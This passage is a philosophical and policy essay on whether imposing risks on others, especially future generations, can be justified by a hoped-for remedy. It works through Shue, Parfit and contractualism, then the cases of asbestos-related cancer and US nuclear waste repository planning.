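In 2017 the philosopher Henry Shue published a starker case. A player spins the chambers of a six-shot revolver with one bullet in it, holds it to the head of a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. If the gun does not fire, he wins £750. If it does, he gets nothing and the sleeper probably dies. The odds are five to one in the player's favour, yet Shue thought it outrageous to take the gamble or to offer it. He pointed to four features:

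1. One person may win and a different person may lose.
2. The person at risk has no chance of the reward.
3. The possible gain is fairly small, and the possible loss is grave.
4. The sleeper has not agreed, and the winner could not possibly compensate him.

Shue criticized climate plans that delay cutting emissions and rely on removing carbon dioxide later, by growing plants for fuel and capturing the carbon when they burn. If such a plan goes badly, poorer people in the future may face severe climate change, food shortages because the fuel crops have taken land and water, or both. He admitted that the danger to food was partly conjecture. His deeper objection was that people today save themselves some effort and expense by transferring the risk to people who are completely at their mercy. He held that the gamble would be unjust even if everything turned out well.

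With six chambers, the bet fails a cost-benefit test, so we can reject it without a theory of consent. If an analyst values a life at £2 million, the expected loss is about £333,000 and the expected gain is £625. A revolver with 3,000 chambers and one bullet is a better test of Shue's point. The expected loss is then about £667 and the expected gain just under £750, so the bet passes. Most people would still think that the player had no right to point the gun at anyone, which suggests that good odds are not enough to justify the risk, at least when the prize is £750.

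The factory case resembles the revolver case in that the towns stand to lose a great deal, have not agreed to the risk, and may gain nothing. It differs in that the customers could gain a lot, especially if the factory makes a medicine that nobody else can supply. The revolver case does not settle whether such a large benefit to some people can justify a risk to others.

### When nobody gets hurt

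Shue claims that a gamble can be wrong even if it turns out well, and people often make similar judgements. *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics* (Ekeli 2004) gives the example of driving too fast where children are playing. The driver is reckless whether or not he hits a child. Ekeli, a philosopher, supports this with an argument from Douglas Lackey. Lackey argued that a person who harms someone performs some basic act, such as pulling a trigger, which only makes the harm more likely. Whether the harm occurs depends on what happens afterwards. He concluded that moral judgement should concentrate on the act and the risk it creates, and that wherever there is a moral rule against causing a harm, there is also one against risking it.

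If Lackey is right, the success or failure of the treatment does not show whether the owners were right to open the factory. If it arrives on time, they may simply have been lucky with other people's health. Owners whose pilot plant had worked on real sludge may have acted well even if the full-sized plant then failed for a reason nobody could have foreseen, while owners who had only an idea may have acted recklessly even if it worked. The outcome still affects what the owners owe afterwards, since people who never fall ill need no medical treatment or damages.

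### If every imposed risk were wrong

Every driver exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them, and anyone who lights a gas stove in a block of flats puts the neighbours at risk in the same way. If it were always wrong to impose a risk on people who had not agreed to it, nobody could drive, and hardly anyone could go about an ordinary day. Pedestrians would be worse off too, because they would lose buses and ambulances.

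One solution is to forbid only risks above a certain level, but that level is hard to find because a right not to be killed does not specify one. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, observed that philosophers had made few attempts to work out which risks are acceptable given people's rights, and that these attempts were only sketches. Small risks also add up. An ordinary car journey is thousands of times less likely to kill someone than the revolver with 3,000 chambers, but people make so many journeys that traffic is practically certain to kill some pedestrians every year.

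The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different answer in 2003. He held that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something weightier overrides it. He argued that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. A pedestrian, for example, can accept the danger from other people's driving because the same arrangement lets her drive, catch a bus or call an ambulance, and its speed limits bind everyone. Hansson's condition requires a benefit to each person exposed, not just an average gain, and Shue's sleeper gets no benefit.

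On Hansson's view, the hope of a remedy can make an arrangement less bad for the person at risk, and sometimes acceptable. Suppose the woman by the river has a 10 per cent chance of an illness as bad for her as losing 100, so her expected loss is 10. In the earlier example, the hope of a treatment cut expected harm by about a quarter, which here would lower her expected loss to about 7.5. If the factory is worth 8 to her, in wages or cheaper goods, she would lose without the hope of a treatment but gains slightly with it. If the factory is worth nothing to her, she loses unless the treatment is certain to come and to work completely.

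Even a slightly good bargain may be unfair, since the owners could be keeping nearly all the gains. It is also hard for people who live at different times to exchange risks. Drivers and pedestrians endanger one another and regularly change places, but towns exposed to the factory's sludge cannot impose a risk in return on people who lived thirty years earlier. A defender of the factory might say that the exchange takes place across generations, with each one inheriting benefits from its predecessors and leaving some risks to its successors. That may be true of roads or vaccines, but it has to hold for the particular people at risk, and a town that inherits little besides a poisoned river has done badly out of the exchange.

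### Before or after the outcome

Contractualists judge an act by what each person could object to. In T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, an act is wrong if any principle that permitted it could reasonably be rejected by somebody. Contractualists of this kind compare the strongest objection any one person has to allowing the act with the strongest objection any one person has to forbidding it, and they don't add up the objections on each side. A million customers who would each save a little on the factory's goods therefore do not together outweigh one person who would die.

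Contractualists disagree about when to compare people's objections to a risk. Some compare them before anyone knows the outcome, and weight each person's objection by the probability that she will be harmed. Driving passes this test easily, because each person faces a tiny chance of death on the roads and benefits greatly from them. Others compare objections after the outcome is known. A pedestrian who has died has a much stronger objection than a driver who would have had to walk, so a strict version of this test would rule out driving. Scanlon avoided that result in 1998 by appealing to precautions. In his view, a low probability of harm did not weaken the victim's complaint, but it did affect how much care the driver had to take. A driver who took proper care could then offer some justification to the family of a person he killed.

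Judging a risk before its outcome is known also has an awkward consequence. Suppose a plan would choose one person in a million by lot for a fatal medical experiment, whose results would lower everyone else's chance of dying from disease. Before the draw, each person might gain more from the research than she risks in the lottery. Everyone would then have reason to accept the plan, but the organisers would still have to force the person chosen to take part. Most people think this is wrong in a way that allowing traffic is not, even though traffic is just as certain to kill someone.

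A hoped-for remedy counts differently under the two tests. Suppose that without a treatment each person in the towns has a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal illness. If contractualists judge before the outcome, they count the hope of a treatment in proportion to its probability, which reduces the chance to about 1 in 67 on the earlier figures. That risk still gives the residents a much stronger objection than any customer's wish for slightly cheaper goods, but their objection might not be stronger than that of a patient who will die without the factory's medicine.

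If contractualists judge the decision afterwards, the hope of a treatment does little to justify it. In about two cases out of three, no treatment arrives and some people fall ill. Telling one of them that she had a one in three chance of rescue would not justify the decision to her. On Scanlon's 1998 view, the owners would have to point to the care they took, such as testing the lining, limiting the amount of sludge, paying for the research and setting a date for stopping if it failed. Confidence in future chemists would not be enough on its own.

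### Would the victims have existed anyway?

All these arguments depend on the assumption that a gamble that goes badly leaves someone worse off. In his work on energy policy and identity, Parfit compared two cases and showed that this assumption may be false when the harm comes late enough.

In the first, which he called the Nuclear Technician, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste. Two centuries later, leaking radiation kills and injures thousands of people. We can assume that the same people would have been born if he had checked the tank, so his laziness made them worse off. The fact that they did not exist at the time does not excuse him. If a man leaves a trap on his land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, he is still to blame.

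In the second case, the Risky Policy, a community chooses between two energy policies. Both are safe for two centuries, but one brings a somewhat higher standard of living during that time and a danger afterwards. The community chooses the risky one, and a similar catastrophe follows. This time the choice has affected who is born, because a different standard of living changes whom people marry and when they conceive. A child conceived a month later would have been a different child. Parfit mentioned the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so altered the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thought it plausible that, after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the safe policy.

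The victims of the Risky Policy therefore owe their existence to it. If their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for them than never existing. This is the non-identity problem. Anyone who believes that a choice can be wrong only if it is worse for someone must conclude that the community did nothing wrong.

Parfit rejected that conclusion and was inclined to think the objection just as strong as in the technician's case. He tested this with two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat those who have it. The second would test women for a different condition before they conceive, and advise those who have it to wait two months until it has passed. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer children a year born with the disability.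 Cancelling the first would be worse for particular children, who would otherwise have been born healthy, while cancelling the second would be worse for no particular child, since waiting would have produced different children. Parfit still judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

To explain this, he needed the principle that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than those who might have lived instead. He admitted that nobody had yet shown why this principle should matter, and that he had no adequate reply to people who rejected it. He said he would be tempted to hide the point about identity from anyone who might conclude from it that the distant future matters less.

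A defender of the Risky Policy might compare the community to a surgeon who scars an unconscious patient's face to save her sight. He harms her without her consent, but he is not to blame, because the operation is not worse for her on balance. Parfit saw two differences. Keeping her sight makes up for the patient's scar, but it is doubtful whether bringing people into existence benefits them. The community could also have had other descendants who would have escaped the catastrophe.

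Contractualists can answer that the victims do have a complaint, because people can impose a risk without knowing exactly who will face it. The community cannot name the people who will live near the waste, but it knows that there will be such people and that they will have strong reasons not to want radiation sickness. Similarly, a couple who ignore a doctor's advice to take a drug before conceiving to prevent birth defects put their child at risk, given what they know, even if by luck the child is healthy. The community owes a justification to whoever turns out to live near the waste, and a slightly higher standard of living for itself is a poor justification. The victims can have reason to blame the people who made the choice even if they are glad to be alive and so cannot entirely regret it.

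This answer explains why gratitude for being alive does not excuse the community. It will not convince someone who thinks that people have a complaint only if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, because no victim is worse off in that sense. That person could still condemn the Risky Policy by accepting Parfit's principle, under which the catastrophe is bad whether or not any victim can complain.

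People who rely on a hoped-for remedy cannot easily use the non-identity problem as a defence. If the Risky Policy were permissible because it is worse for nobody, the community would not need a cure for radiation sickness to justify it. Anyone who offers the hope of a cure as a justification already assumes that the victims would have a claim to one. The problem also applies to fewer of the victims over periods as short as the factory's, since many of them are already alive when it opens. And once the victims exist, withholding a treatment makes them worse off, as the technician's laziness did.

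### Does ignorance of the future excuse anyone?

Another defence of the owners relies on the widely held view that people are responsible for the consequences of an action only if they could have foreseen them. Nobody can foresee what chemistry or medicine will be like in two centuries, so perhaps nobody can foresee that today's waste will hurt anyone, and nobody is to blame if it does.

Ekeli accepted part of this, arguing that responsibility to later generations is limited because foresight is limited. People today cannot tell which fuels their descendants will want, for example, and coal and oil may be worth little to a society with cheap solar power. But later people will still need food, clean water, air and shelter, and will fall ill without them. Anyone who damages the resources that meet those needs can foresee the kind of harm that may follow.

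He also distinguished ignorance from uncertainty. A person is ignorant if she does not know what could go wrong, and uncertain if she knows what could go wrong but not whether it will. Unavoidable ignorance is an excuse, but uncertainty is not. Someone who knowingly runs a substantial and unjustifiable risk with other people's interests is reckless.

The factory's owners know that the sludge will poison the river once the lining fails. They are uncertain only about whether somebody will have found a treatment by then. That uncertainty doesn't excuse them, just as a man who fires into a crowd isn't excused by not knowing how good the local surgeons are. The owners would have a better excuse if the sludge had seemed harmless and no reasonable test could have detected that it was toxic.

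Ekeli named the economists Julian Simon and Wilfred Beckerman among the writers who were confident that human ingenuity would deal with such problems. He agreed that past experience makes further progress likely, but gave four reasons not to rely on it. New technologies may not be sufficient for the particular dangers people leave behind, and they may bring dangers of their own. Not knowing what will be invented is no more reason to assume a remedy than to rule one out. Finally, inventions do not appear by themselves, and Ekeli followed the legal scholar Christopher Stone in noting that a large, expensive remedy that no market will reward needs political commitment, especially in the research stage.

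His own rule applies when scientific evidence indicates that an activity may threaten later people's ability to meet their basic physical needs. Those responsible should then give up the activity, regulate it to make the harm less likely, or set aside resources, including knowledge, that will help later people deal with the threat. The rule does not require a tested remedy. Owners would be doing some of what he asks if they paid for serious research into a treatment, but not if they merely expected one.

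Ekeli allowed that the rule might be overridden when people alive today cannot meet their basic needs without the activity. Unforeseen developments may help later people, and several generations can contribute to meeting their needs, whereas only the present generation can meet present needs. In such cases, the hope of a future remedy counts in favour of going ahead. It helps justify a factory that makes water-purification tablets for people who have no clean water, but not one that makes slightly better paint.

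### When the people at risk also gain

Suppose that everyone in the towns works at the factory or depends on its goods, knows about the sludge, and agrees to the opening. This is as if Shue's sleeper had woken up and pointed the revolver at his own head for a prize he would collect himself. He may be foolish, but he is risking only his own life. Each townsperson can now weigh her own chance of illness against her own gain, and expected-value reasoning is best suited to that comparison. She may reasonably rely on a treatment that is only hoped for, as patients sometimes accept a drug that has no antidote, provided the engineers have told her honestly how far along the treatment is.

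Real towns seldom fit this description. A worker on a good wage and a pensioner who fishes in the river do not get the same bargain, even if the town gains overall. If 60 per cent vote to open the factory, the other 40 per cent have not agreed to it, though they had a say. Some who voted for it may have done so because there was no other work. Their agreement still counts for something, but it is weaker evidence that the terms are fair than agreement from people who could easily have refused.

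Children and people not yet born cannot agree to a risk. Ekeli considered letting a forum of scientists and affected people decide which risks are reasonable, with representatives for later generations. It is unclear who should choose the representatives, and the generations they speak for may want different things. Ekeli took an example from Stone in which unrestrained emissions benefit the next several generations and bring disaster after about two hundred years. A guardian appointed for "the future" would have to decide which of these generations to represent.

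Compensation might give future people a share of the gain, but they cannot say in advance how much would be enough. Ekeli also questioned how far manufactured goods can replace the natural resources people need to survive.

The overlap between those who gain and those at risk also shrinks with time. A thirty-year-old who takes a job at the factory will be sixty when the lining fails. The river may then be poisoned, but she will have had three decades of wages. If the lining lasted three hundred years, nobody who had voted for the factory, worked there or bought its goods in the early years would be alive to drink the water.

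## Does a possible cure for cancer excuse exposing people to carcinogens?

In the example so far, the towns are safe until the lining fails. Suppose that instead of sludge, the factory produces a gas that causes cancer. People breathe it from the first day, and tumours appear about thirty years later. The owners say that doctors will probably be able to cure cancer by then, so there is no need to stop the release.

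Most people would reject this argument, including many who share the owners' confidence in medicine. Yet it follows the same steps as the case for the original factory. Anyone who rejects it for the gas but accepts it for another technology needs to explain how the two differ.

### People who have counted on a cure

Specialists have seriously used the prospect of a cancer cure to argue against rules on nuclear waste. In *Faulty Assumptions for Repository Requirements*, Sutcliffe (1999), who worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, objected to American rules that limit releases from a repository for 10,000 years. The rules guard against the possibility that someone in the far future will drill a well nearby, drink contaminated water and die of cancer. Sutcliffe thought that people would test the water first and would have little need for wells in a desert. He also expected medicine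 to prevent, treat or cure cancer effectively within 100 to 1,000 years. He concluded that monitored, retrievable storage was the best option for now.

An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International made a similar case for Britain. It proposed surface stores designed to last about 2,000 years, to allow time for one of three developments: a way of turning the waste into short-lived material, reliable transport into space, or medical advances that reduce or remove the risk of cancer from radiation. It also proposed spending part of the money saved on research, including cancer research.

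Moeller (2009), in *The 2001 and 2008 Yucca Mountain Repository Standards*, used the same hope for better cancer treatment to support burying nuclear waste. He was a radiation-protection specialist who wanted the planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada to go ahead. Scientists estimate the extra cancer deaths from a dose of radiation partly as a multiple of the existing death rate from that cancer. If the death rate from stomach cancer halves, the estimated number of extra deaths from a given dose to the stomach also halves. Moeller therefore wanted the standard to limit risk rather than dose, so that it could take account of better medicine.

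However, a limit on deaths would have the odd result of allowing more cancers as treatment improves. Suppose a permitted dose causes 20 cancers, 10 of them fatal. If doctors learn to save half the patients who would have died, a limit of 10 deaths permits twice the dose. There would then be 40 cancers and still 10 deaths, and the 20 additional people who fall ill and recover would not count toward the limit. A limit on the number of cancers would avoid this, but it would not permit a higher dose when treatment improved.

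These proposals are much milder than the plea about the gas. The waste already existed, or would come from stations already running, and all three writers wanted to contain it. Sutcliffe also thought the danger was tiny even without medical progress. He cited an estimate that one year's spent fuel from a large reactor would eventually cause 0.18 cancer deaths, compared with 75 from the air pollution of a coal plant producing the same amount of electricity. His case depends heavily on a cure only if that estimate is badly wrong, and he said less about what happens if no cure comes.

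He did consider that science might stop advancing or that people might forget where the waste was. He replied that such a society would have far worse problems than nuclear waste. That may well be true, but it is an argument about priorities. Those other problems would not make the water any safer, and people who had lost track of a repository would probably have lost much of their medicine too.

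Forecasts of a cure have not done well so far. Moeller reported polling leading American cancer specialists in 1997, including the director of the National Cancer Institute. They agreed that doctors would be able to prevent or cure essentially all common cancers within 50 to 100 years. He also cited a newer assessment that this could happen by 2030 at the latest, and perhaps by 2020. The earlier date has passed, and the American Cancer Society projects 626,140 cancer deaths in the United States for 2026. The specialists' forecast will not expire for decades. Moeller could also say that a delay of several centuries would matter little for waste that leaks thousands of years from now, but a cure that late would not help people who breathe a carcinogen today.

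### Why cancer is a good case for the plea

If a hoped-for remedy can ever excuse a harmful exposure, exposure to carcinogens should be among the easiest to excuse. Cancer often appears decades after exposure, a delay called latency, which gives doctors time to find a treatment.

The research also doesn't depend on the polluter. Cancer treatments have an enormous market, unlike the large, unprofitable remedies that worried Ekeli, and governments and charities also pay for research. Rich countries, at least, already have hospitals that can deliver a new drug to the people who need it.

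Medicine also has a record of success. Sutcliffe pointed out that only about 4 per cent of children with leukaemia survived in the early 1970s, compared with over 80 per cent by the late 1990s. An employer in the 1960s who counted on future doctors would have had better odds than most people who rely on a remedy that does not yet exist.

### What happened to people who breathed asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, insulates well and costs little. It can also cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lung. Doctors in South Africa had linked mesothelioma to asbestos by 1960. A man who started insulating pipes with asbestos in 1965, aged twenty-five, might fall ill with mesothelioma in 2000, aged sixty. That delay would be typical, since the trade publication CancerNetwork gives the usual gap between exposure and mesothelioma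 as 20 to 40 years.

Thirty-five years of cancer research had done very little for him. In 2002, CancerNetwork reported from a medical conference that there was still no approved or effective chemotherapy for the disease. *Phase III study of pemetrexed in combination with cisplatin versus cisplatin alone* (2003), which reported the trial that changed treatment, put median survival at six to nine months. Unless he joined a trial, he would probably have died before doctors had anything much better to offer.

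The researchers enrolled patients who had not had chemotherapy and whom surgery could not cure, and randomly assigned them to cisplatin, an older cancer drug, or to cisplatin with a newer one, pemetrexed. Median survival was 12.1 months with both drugs and 9.3 months with cisplatin alone. A year after treatment began, about 50 per cent of patients given both drugs were alive, compared with 38 per cent of those given only cisplatin. UChicago Medicine's *Drug combination extends survival in mesothelioma* (2003) quotes the study's director, Nicholas Vogelzang, calling the combination the first therapy for mesothelioma "that makes a difference". A workmate who had started on the same day in 1965 but fallen ill in 2005 could have had the new treatment, which would have given him about three more months, judging by the medians.

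The next large advance came from immunotherapy, which helps the patient's immune system attack the tumour. *First-line nivolumab plus ipilimumab in unresectable malignant pleural mesothelioma (CheckMate 743)*, published by Baas, Scherpereel and colleagues in 2021, reports a trial that randomly assigned 605 patients in 21 countries to either two immunotherapy drugs, nivolumab and ipilimumab, or chemotherapy with pemetrexed plus cisplatin or a related drug. Median survival was 18.1 months on immunotherapy and 14.1 months on chemotherapy. After two years, 41 per cent of the immunotherapy group and 27 per cent of the chemotherapy group were alive. After three years, the figures were 23 and 15 per cent, according to a later analysis summarised by the European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO). Bristol Myers Squibb, which makes both immunotherapy drugs, paid for the trial.

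Treatment extended survival by 2.8 months in the older trial and 4 months in the newer one. Comparing the 9.3 months of the older trial with the 18.1 months of the newer one would wrongly suggest that treatment had doubled survival. Patients on much the same chemotherapy lived two months longer in the second trial than in the first, so the two groups of patients, or their general care, must have differed. Results may also be worse outside trials, where patients are often frailer. *Real-World Outcomes of Patients With Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma* followed 109 Swiss patients who received the two immunotherapy drugs. Median survival was 12.6 months among those who received them as their first treatment, although that group had fewer than fifty patients.

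Few patients live for five years. *Occupational and Environmental Asbestos Exposure and Survival of Patients with Asbestos-Related Cancer* puts five-year survival below 5 per cent, and *Safety of First-Line Nivolumab Plus Ipilimumab in Very Old (≥ 80 Years)* puts it at about 10 per cent. More than half a century after the man first breathed the fibres, doctors could give most patients some extra months but could cure very few.

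The latency of mesothelioma also varies from person to person. *Emerging Strategies in the Diagnosis and Treatment of Pleural Mesothelioma* gives a range of 10 to 50 years. People with heavy exposure at work tend to fall ill sooner, while those with lighter exposure, for example at home, may have a median latency of more than 40 years. The workers who had breathed the most asbestos were therefore likely to need a cure first, and doctors would have had to find one by about 1975 for the whole workforce of 1965 to benefit.

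Worse, the long latency that gave medicine time to find a cure also meant that people kept being exposed for years before anyone could count the deaths. An employer who stopped using asbestos in 2000 because no cure had come could have protected new workers, but not the man who started in 1965. *Paradoxical Improvement in Malignant Pleural Mesothelioma Outcomes Following Delayed Treatment Initiation* notes that limits on asbestos often take several decades to visibly reduce the number of cases. About 35,000 people died of mesothelioma worldwide in 2019, and researchers attribute about 180,000 lung cancer deaths a year to asbestos.

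### Progress against other cancers

Someone who had bet on cancer medicine in general would have been largely right. In the United States, five-year survival for all cancers together rose from 49 per cent in the mid-1970s, a figure given in the Cancer Research Institute's *Cancer in 2026*, to 70 per cent for people diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. The second figure comes from the American Cancer Society's annual report, *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026). These are relative survival rates, which compare patients with similar people in the general population. The report gives these changes since the mid-1990s:

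| Cancer | Five-year survival, mid-1990s | Five-year survival, 2015–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 63% | 70% |
| Myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow | 32% | 62% |
| Melanoma that has spread to distant parts of the body | 16% | 35% |
| Lung cancer that has spread only nearby | 20% | 37% |
| Liver cancer | 7% | 22% |
| Lung cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body | 2% | 10% |

The American Cancer Society (2026) reported that five-year survival for lung cancer as a whole rose from 15 to 28 per cent. This will have helped some people with asbestos-related lung cancer, but most still die within five years.

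These figures somewhat overstate what treatment has achieved. If doctors find a tumour two years earlier, the patient lives two years longer after diagnosis even if she dies on the same day she would have otherwise. Death rates avoid that problem, and they have fallen too. The report estimates that the decline since 1991 has averted 4.8 million deaths. It lists less smoking as a main cause, alongside earlier detection and better treatment, so part of the progress came from keeping people away from a carcinogen.

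Nobody in 1965 could have said which cancers would become more treatable. An employer who exposed his workers to asbestos had no reason to expect that patients with myeloma would eventually do so much better than patients with mesothelioma. The 70 per cent figure is an average over many diseases, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to people whose exposure leads to a particular one.

It is also a mistake to treat that average as if it were spread over the workforce. If medicine will learn to cure half of all types of cancer within forty years, and nobody can tell which half, the expected number of deaths from a new carcinogen falls by half. But if the substance causes only one type, either everyone who falls ill late enough to receive a cure will be cured, or no one will. Exposing more workers does not bring the result closer to the average, because they all depend on the same discovery.

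### What the regulators count

The strictest American rule on carcinogens is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which bars the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from approving a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. It contains no exception for small doses or large benefits. Congress passed a similar clause for colourings in 1960.

The FDA applied the second clause in January 2025, when it revoked permission to use the dye Red No. 3 in food and in medicines that people swallow. Studies had found tumours in male rats given high doses. The agency said the tumours came from a hormonal process particular to male rats, and studies in people and other animals had not shown the same effect. The law still required it to withdraw the dye, and it gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply. The rule is blunt, although little is lost by giving up a red dye.

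Congress has been less strict when people wanted the product more. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after tests in rats. Many people with diabetes relied on it, and Congress blocked the ban for 18 months, ordered more research and warning labels, and later extended the delay several times. Scientists eventually concluded that the way saccharin caused tumours in rats did not apply to people, and Congress dropped the labels in 2000. Legislators had used the delay to learn more about the danger, rather than asking consumers to rely on a future treatment for bladder cancer.

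For pesticides, Congress replaced the Delaney Clause in 1996. By then chemists could detect very small traces in food, which made a ban on any detectable carcinogen hard to apply. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must now find a "reasonable certainty" that a residue will do no harm. For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, it has generally taken this to mean that a lifetime of exposure adds no more than about a one in a million chance of cancer. The law allows a somewhat higher risk for some existing residues if losing the pesticide would create a greater danger to health or seriously disrupt the food supply.

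The EPA tolerates higher risks in other settings. When it cleans up contaminated land, it generally aims for an added lifetime cancer risk between one in 10,000 and one in a million. For hazardous air pollutants, it has treated about one in 10,000 as the highest risk the most exposed person should normally face, while trying to keep as many people as possible below one in a million. If all 340 million Americans faced a one in a million risk, it would cause about 340 cancers over their lifetimes, or about five a year. The EPA's estimates are deliberately cautious, so the true number could be lower.

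None of these rules makes allowance for a future cure. Under the Delaney Clause, the only question is whether the substance causes cancer, and a cure would not change that. The EPA's estimates for chemicals usually concern the chance of developing cancer, fatal or not, so even an existing cure would not lower them.

In the preamble to its *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, NV* (2001), the EPA explained that analysts assessing nuclear waste disposal must allow for changes in geology, water and climate but hold human knowledge and technical ability at today's level. Under the regulation itself, which FindLaw reproduces, they should not project "increases or decreases of human knowledge or technology". So they may assume neither a cure for cancer nor the collapse of medicine. Parker (2010), in *Why We Can Not “Solve” The Radioactive Waste “Problem”*,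 listed medical treatment among the things planners must unrealistically assume will stay the same.

Parker was right that the assumption is almost certainly false, but the EPA made it for a practical reason. People can imagine any number of future societies, and choosing among them would make licensing much harder without making anyone demonstrably safer. This is a reason to leave a possible cure out of the calculation, though it does not settle whether counting on one would be wrong. A regulator who did want to include a cure would still have to estimate the probability of a particular cure at a particular time, and the history of mesothelioma suggests that nobody could have estimated this well.

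These regulators do not require a cure before they permit an exposure, either. Petrol contains benzene, which causes leukaemia, yet governments have let people use it without waiting for a reliable cure. Regulators mostly try to keep exposure low enough that few people will need treatment. That approach works when they can measure the dose and estimate its effects.

### Where the comparison with carcinogens breaks down

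The chimney case seems easy partly because there is so little reason to release the gas. People can often replace a carcinogen at moderate cost. For example, builders can insulate pipes with glass fibre, and confectioners can colour sweets with beetroot. If a filter could remove the gas, the owners' hope for a cure would only be an excuse for not buying the filter.

The answer is less obvious when the exposure brings a large benefit. Chlorine kills the germs that cause cholera and typhoid, but it also reacts with plant matter in the water to form small amounts of compounds that cause cancer in animals. Water companies can reduce these compounds or use other disinfectants, but some of those also have harmful by-products. The people who drink chlorinated water get the protection as well as the risk, unlike neighbours who breathe a factory's gas for someone else's profit. A town with no other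 affordable way to disinfect its water should use chlorine even if nobody ever cures cancer, though the hope of a cure makes the case slightly stronger.

Another difference is that a cure comes only after somebody has fallen ill. In the immunotherapy trial, patients received one of the drugs every two weeks for up to two years. About 30 per cent had severe side effects, a similar share to that on chemotherapy, and three of the 300 patients who received the drugs died from the treatment. A better cure might be much gentler, but patients would still go through the diagnosis, the fear and the time in hospital.

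The comparison with cancer understates the value of remedies that work before anyone is hurt, because even a perfect cure comes after the patient has fallen ill. Suppose the illness and its treatment count as a loss of 30, and death as a further loss of 70. Without a cure the patient dies, and the loss is 100. A cure that always works reduces it to 30. If there is an even chance that such a cure will arrive in time, the expected loss is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100 = 65, which is only about a third lower than with no cure. A process that destroyed the factory's sludge before it leaked would leave nobody ill, so the same chance of success would halve the expected loss.

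People also know more about the harm from carcinogens than about the harm from many new technologies. Once researchers have established that a substance causes cancer, they know its victims will have a recognisable disease, even if doctors often cannot tell which tumours it caused. The harm from a new technology may be uncertain and may never happen, which makes the technology easier to defend than a known carcinogen. But this uncertainty also makes a later remedy harder to count on, because researchers have little idea what to look for. Oncologists at least knew they were trying to treat mesothelioma, and they had patients on whom to test their drugs.

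## What happened when nuclear power went ahead without a way to dispose of its waste?

Nuclear engineers understood their hazard better than most employers who used asbestos understood theirs. They could measure the radioactivity of spent fuel, calculate how fast it would fall, and say roughly what diseases the fuel would cause if it escaped. From the 1950s most of them expected to bury the fuel deep underground, and governments opened power stations expecting the same. Seventy years later, nobody has put spent fuel from a power station into a permanent repository.

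### Why engineers expected to bury the waste

Used fuel from a nuclear reactor contains two main kinds of dangerous material. Fission products, the fragments of split uranium atoms, are the greater danger at first. A person standing unshielded beside newly discharged fuel would quickly receive a fatal dose of their penetrating radiation. Fission products decay fairly fast. Caesium-137, one of the most important, loses half its radioactivity every thirty years, so after 600 years about a millionth is left.

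The main danger then comes from actinides, which are heavy atoms such as plutonium. Their radiation is less intense, but they are highly toxic and last much longer. *Energy and the Future* (MacLean and Brown, 1983) gives a rough index on which the waste takes about 10,000 years to become no more toxic than the uranium ore it came from. The index does not account for how concentrated the material is. Shrader-Frechette put the dangerous life of plutonium at more than 250,000 years.

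In 1955, two years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened, researchers representing the US National Academy of Sciences recommended burying nuclear waste deep underground. Some rock formations have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years, so rock could go on isolating the waste after everyone had stopped looking after it. That mattered because no government has lasted 10,000 years. The researchers had a plausible remedy, but no site, tested design or community that had agreed to take the waste.

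### A date that kept moving

In 1976 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to stop licensing reactors until it had established that safe waste disposal was possible. The commission refused, but said it would not continue licensing them without reasonable confidence that safe disposal would be available in due course. In 1979 a federal appeals court told the commission to examine whether that confidence was justified. The case concerned extra storage for spent fuel at two plants whose licences would expire between 2007 and 2009, and the court wanted to know whether the fuel could be moved elsewhere by then.

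The commission answered in 1984 with the first of its "waste confidence" findings. It concluded that disposal in a mined repository was feasible, that at least one repository would be available by 2007 to 2009, and that fuel could stay safely at a reactor for at least thirty years after the licence expired. An accompanying rule barred opponents of a plant from arguing at its licensing hearing that no repository existed. Reactors could get licences before there was a remedy because the commission expected one.

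Official dates for the repository changed as follows:

| Year | Who set the date | Expected opening | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | President Carter | Around the mid-1990s | About 15 |
| 1982 | Congress, as a legal deadline for taking fuel | January 1998 | About 15 |
| 1984 | NRC | 2007 to 2009 | 23 to 25 |
| 1990 | NRC | By 2025 | 35 |
| 2010 | NRC | "When necessary" | No date |

Carter's timetable set the earliest of these dates, but MacLean and Brown noted that it was slower than many people wanted, because it left time to test four or five sites in different kinds of rock.

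Between 1984 and 1990, the commission moved its forecast date back by at least sixteen years. By 2010 the government was trying to abandon its only candidate site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The commission then dropped the date, so no delay could prove its forecast wrong. It also raised the period of safe storage after a licence expires from thirty years to sixty.

The finding that a repository is feasible has held up much better than the predicted opening dates. Geologists and engineers can study whether a repository would work, but when one opens depends on Congress, state governments and local people, and the commission had no special skill in predicting what they would do. The American forecasters treated the equivalent of the factory's 0.8 chance of delivery as close to certain.

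### The court asks what happens if no repository comes

Several states, a Native American community living beside a nuclear plant, and environmental groups challenged the 2010 findings. In June 2012, in *New York v. NRC*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck them down. The judges held that environmental law required the commission to examine what would happen if its findings were wrong, without themselves finding that storage was dangerous or that a repository would never open.

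The commission had not studied the effects of never having a repository, and the judges said it seemed to have no long-term plan beyond hoping for one. They also faulted its case for sixty years of storage. The commission had looked at past leaks from the pools where spent fuel cools, but had not properly examined future ones. It had also argued that a pool fire was very unlikely without working out how much harm one would do.

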